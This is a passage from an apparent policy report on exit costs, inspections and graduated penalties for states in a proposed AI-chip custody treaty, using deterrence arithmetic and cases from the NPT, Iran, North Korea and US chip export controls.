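The expected penalty depends on both the chance of detection and the size of the punishment. At a 30% chance of detection, the punishment needed to deter E is about 0.72, or nearly three-quarters of the value of the whole agreement. At 10%, it rises to 2.15, more than E would gain by winning the race. Better inspections would therefore deter E more effectively than harsher threats.

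Penalties must also apply after withdrawal. If E could escape punishment by leaving after being caught, it would face only the exit cost of 0.2. The expected penalty would drop to 0.06 and cheating would be worth 1.155. North Korea's exit came close to this, since it left while already in breach and kept what it had gained.

The margins here are small, and E might choose differently with different numbers. But a cost that applies only to leaving always makes cheating more attractive compared with leaving.

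### What exit costs can achieve

One argument for making members lose a lot if they leave is that each then has less reason to fear that another is about to leave, and therefore less reason to move first. Aarne and Petrie add that rules nobody can drop alone would guarantee every key holder some lasting say over AI. That guarantee matters most for a militarily strong state that is falling behind in AI, which might otherwise be tempted to use its military advantage while it still had one.

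Costs that take effect over time also give the remaining parties a chance to respond. Losing working chips can also lower the departing state's chance of winning. In the example above, leaving is worse than staying if it cuts E's chance of winning from 65% to below 62%, even without any other cost. Letting E's chips lapse could easily do that if it stopped most of E's frontier AI work. But this would not affect a state that cheated without being caught, because the others would go on renewing its chips.

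Exit costs can also discourage blackmail. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) find that states usually withdraw, or threaten to, in order to bargain for changes. By some calculations, they carry out only about 10% of their threats. In 2018, for instance, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. It won lower costs and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. A key holder that could leave a custody treaty with little penalty might make similar demands every time the chips needed renewing.

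States that leave already suffer some damage without any special penalty. *Exit from International Organizations*, a 2025 book by the same two researchers, associates withdrawal with lower investor confidence and worse perceptions of political risk. Other states become less willing to sign treaties with the departing state, which is also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. But the material losses from leaving economic organisations are limited on average, partly because states tend to leave when they will lose little by it.

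Those costs would probably be too weak to keep the most important key holders from leaving. The United States and China have permanent seats on the Council and need no votes to keep them. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason states comply when they cannot halt one another's AI development, but notes that it matters most if states with and without advanced AI will keep gaining from trade with each other. A government that expected to win the AI race might not care much about its reputation afterwards.

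### Whether states would still join

High exit costs weaken the insurance that a right to leave provides, so they may keep states from joining at all. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) places exit clauses among several tools that treaty makers use to manage uncertainty. Governments considering an AI treaty face such uncertainty because they cannot predict how dangerous or useful AI will be in five years.

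Insurance of this kind matters most to states that others can outvote. International organisations that decide by majority are more likely to have exit clauses than those that require unanimity. A member of a 3-of-5 arrangement would therefore have more reason to insist on an easy exit than a member with a veto. The threshold that best protects the others if E leaves would also give E the most reason to want a way out.

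Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, doubts that staying outside would be attractive, because members would try to stop non-members from acquiring AI infrastructure. A state could join and receive chips to run existing models, or refuse and either go without chips or risk having members disrupt its AI work. A state thinking of leaving would face the same choice. Scher attributes this mainly to the assumed situation, in which some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence, and has little confidence in the draft's withdrawal terms.

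The threat of exclusion gives states that import their chips a good reason to join. It is less convincing for the first members, because they cannot be excluded from a group that does not exist yet. The United States and its allies control most of the supply, and China has a chip industry of its own. If those states do not join, the others will have little to withhold from outsiders.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recorded 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and did not find that states were more likely to leave organisations with tougher enforcement. This is somewhat reassuring about states that have already joined, but states that disliked tough enforcement may never have joined those organisations. The data also cover only open departures, so they omit states that stayed and ignored the rules.

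### Building chips before leaving

A state that expects to lose its chips when it leaves the treaty can prepare by making its own, although Aarne and Petrie expect this to take long enough for the other members to react.

China's experience since the United States began restricting its access to advanced AI chips in 2022 is the nearest test. The restrictions resemble the penalty a departing state would face, although China did not incur them by leaving a treaty. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), Chinese companies have adapted to them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive model at much lower cost than its American rivals, helped by better memory management and training on synthetic data. Smugglers have reportedly brought in restricted chips through countries including Malaysia and Singapore. The article also cites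 a 2023 phone from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei that had 5G despite American controls meant to prevent it.

The same article accepts that the controls have limited the computing power available to Chinese companies. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which is a real but short lead for a policy that has run for four years.

How far the controls caused China's push for self-reliance is hard to tell, because the Chinese government had set targets for domestic chip production in 2015, well before the controls, and would probably have pursued them anyway. American policy has also been inconsistent. The Trump administration relaxed the rules on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and put a 25% tariff on them, while Congress tried to tighten controls. Chinese companies therefore had a strong reason to find alternatives and could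 still buy some foreign chips in the meantime.

A member of a custody treaty would be in a similar position. It would know for years that leaving meant losing its chips, and it would have access to foreign ones while it prepared. DeepSeek's success also suggests that a departing state might need fewer chips than the other parties expected.

The remaining parties could monitor chip factories as closely as data centres, because a new advanced factory takes years to build and is hard to hide. They could also deliberately keep production spread across several countries, as Aarne and Petrie suggest after observing that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. This would work better than a larger exit penalty, which would only give E a stronger reason to build its own factories. But China is unlikely to give up its chip industry to make other states feel safer.

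### Iran: staying in without complying

Iran shows what can happen when exit costs are high but a state no longer sees much benefit in membership. After the American and Israeli strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, it remained a party to the NPT but passed a law suspending access for IAEA inspectors. According to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026), the IAEA estimates that Iran has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors could not verify where much of it was, according to the same article.

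The United States and Israel began a second round of strikes on 28 February 2026. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that an Iranian lawmaker introduced a bill to withdraw from the treaty a month later. Parliament was not meeting in person at the time, and any such law would also need the approval of the Guardian Council, which can veto legislation.

The campaign for withdrawal revived on 20 September, when the lawmaker Hossein-Ali Hajideligani submitted another urgent bill, arguing that after two rounds of attacks membership brought Iran nothing but harm. But Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, said Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, according to *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), a report in the Egyptian newspaper فيتو. Ardestani also warned that even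 debating withdrawal could harm Iran and might distance China and Russia from it, and said senior officials had given instructions not to leave.

Since then, Iranian officials have continued to discuss withdrawal but have made no decision. Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) reported on 29 September that the deputy speaker had said parliament would consider a withdrawal proposal. On 28 October Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, said the legal preparations were complete if the country had the will to act, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *伊朗议会官员：退出《不扩散核武器条约》计划已准备就绪* (2026). In mid-November another senior lawmaker called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

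In the latest statements, from 23 November, Azizi said that the bills were ready and parliament could pass them urgently, but that Iran's top leadership would have to decide first. The foreign ministry's spokesman said that the treaty applied to Iran for as long as it remained a member. Iran had therefore not begun the three-month notice period. NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language news site in Israel, reported both statements in *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026).

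The analysts DW interviewed think Iran gains more from threatening to leave than from leaving. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, expects other governments to take withdrawal as a sign that Iran wants a bomb, or at least the option of one, which could bring more economic pressure and further attacks. Withdrawal could also complicate cooperation with Russia, which is involved in Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst, points out that Iran keeps others uncertain about its capabilities and intentions by staying in while restricting inspections.

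High exit costs probably help to explain why Iran is still a member, but they have not restored inspections. Iran restricted the inspectors openly rather than cheating in secret, as in the example above, but the other parties have still kept a member whose nuclear material they cannot locate. Their position would be worse if Iran followed Ardestani's advice, because the notice period would begin only after Iran had a weapon. Ardestani is one lawmaker, and the Iranian government denies seeking nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning would apply to a state that planned to unlock its governed chips before announcing its exit.

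Tying renewals for governed chips to inspections would remove much of the advantage of staying in the treaty without complying, but it would not stop a state that admitted inspectors and deceived them.

### Acting before the cut-off

A state that expects to lose something valuable may act while it still has it. E could rush a dangerous training run before its chips stopped working, seize foreign-owned data centres on its soil, or threaten force to keep receiving signatures. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off most of its oil. Japan was already at war in China and had other reasons to attack the United States, but its shrinking oil reserves were one reason it did so in December instead of waiting.

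The other side may also act early. Bayat worries that a withdrawal notice from Iran could make further military action more likely, and the notice period would give Israel and the United States three months to consider it. In a custody treaty, the remaining parties might similarly strike E's data centres before E's obligations ended. A government that feared this would have another reason not to give notice.

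The best reply is to avoid a sudden cut-off. If the remaining parties kept renewing the authorisations for E's chips until the exit date, and the chips then dropped to baseline rules instead of locking, E would have less to lose on any particular day. Letting E regain full use of its chips if it changed course would also help. None of this would reassure a government that wanted frontier AI above all, because it would still lose that. Against such a state, the others would have to rely on short authorisation lifetimes.

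### Which costs deter best

Penalties for breaking the rules are the most useful, because they make cheating less attractive without making honest withdrawal harder. Helfer argues that scholars have too often reduced a state's options to complying or defecting, when a state that gives notice and opens itself to scrutiny is in a very different position from one that quietly shirks its duties. A custody treaty should preserve that difference by ensuring that a state loses less if it leaves after passing a full inspection than if it leaves under suspicion. Penalties for earlier violations should still apply after a state leaves.

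Penalties should also be automatic where the facts are easy to check, such as whether an authorisation has expired, so that a state's friends cannot delay them as China did for North Korea in the Security Council. However, automatic penalties can punish a compliant state, for example if a clerical error makes its chips appear to be missing.

Most penalties should be reversible because a departing state may return. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that about half of the states that leave an international organisation later rejoin. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice and returned twice, and its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. If the remaining parties had destroyed a departing state's chips, they would have less to offer it for coming back. A reversible penalty does leave the departing state with chips it can try to unlock, so destruction might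 be justified after a major violation, but it seems a poor response to lawful withdrawal.

Graduated penalties give a state a reason to stop after a small violation. If the punishment for a minor offence were as severe as that for a major one, an offender might as well continue. In Aarne and Petrie's model, any detected violation ends the agreement, but they recognise that real misconduct ranges from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. They suggest that a state caught cheating could rebuild trust by temporarily accepting more intrusive inspections.

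The following scale is one way to combine these features. It assumes that renewals normally last three months and that the other parties can reach the signing threshold without E.

| What E does | What follows automatically | How E can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| refuses one inspection | its next renewals last one month | admits the inspectors |
| cannot account for some chips | those chips get no renewals, and inspectors count the rest | finds the chips or shows that they no longer exist |
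| expels inspectors or opens chip enclosures | it loses its signing rights, and its chips drop to baseline rules at the next expiry | readmits inspectors and accepts a full count |
| trains a forbidden model | the same, plus export bans that continue if it leaves | accepts intrusive inspections for several years |
| leaves lawfully after a clean final inspection | it loses its signing rights, and its chips drop to baseline rules on the exit date | rejoins |

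A graduated scale of penalties would be too slow against a breakout, so the parties should be able to go straight to the heavier ones when they find a serious violation. Even lawful withdrawal would be a serious setback for a state that wanted to build frontier AI. The remaining parties cannot avoid that without letting the departing state use governed chips for the work the treaty restricts. They can offset it by inspecting more thoroughly, which makes cheating harder, and by leaving the departing state enough computing power for ordinary uses.

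These penalties would work best on states that depend on imported chips. For the United States and China, the value of staying may matter more than the cost of leaving. In the illustrative example, if the agreement were worth 1.06 to E instead of 1, E would stay and comply with no exit cost and no increase in the penalty for cheating. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that a state behind in AI could offer the leader concessions to join. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend that organisations regularly review their rules with all members, so that grievances do not build up until someone threatens to leave. Members of a custody treaty could hold such a review whenever they agreed on new chip rules, and use it to adjust how they share access to chips and the benefits of AI.
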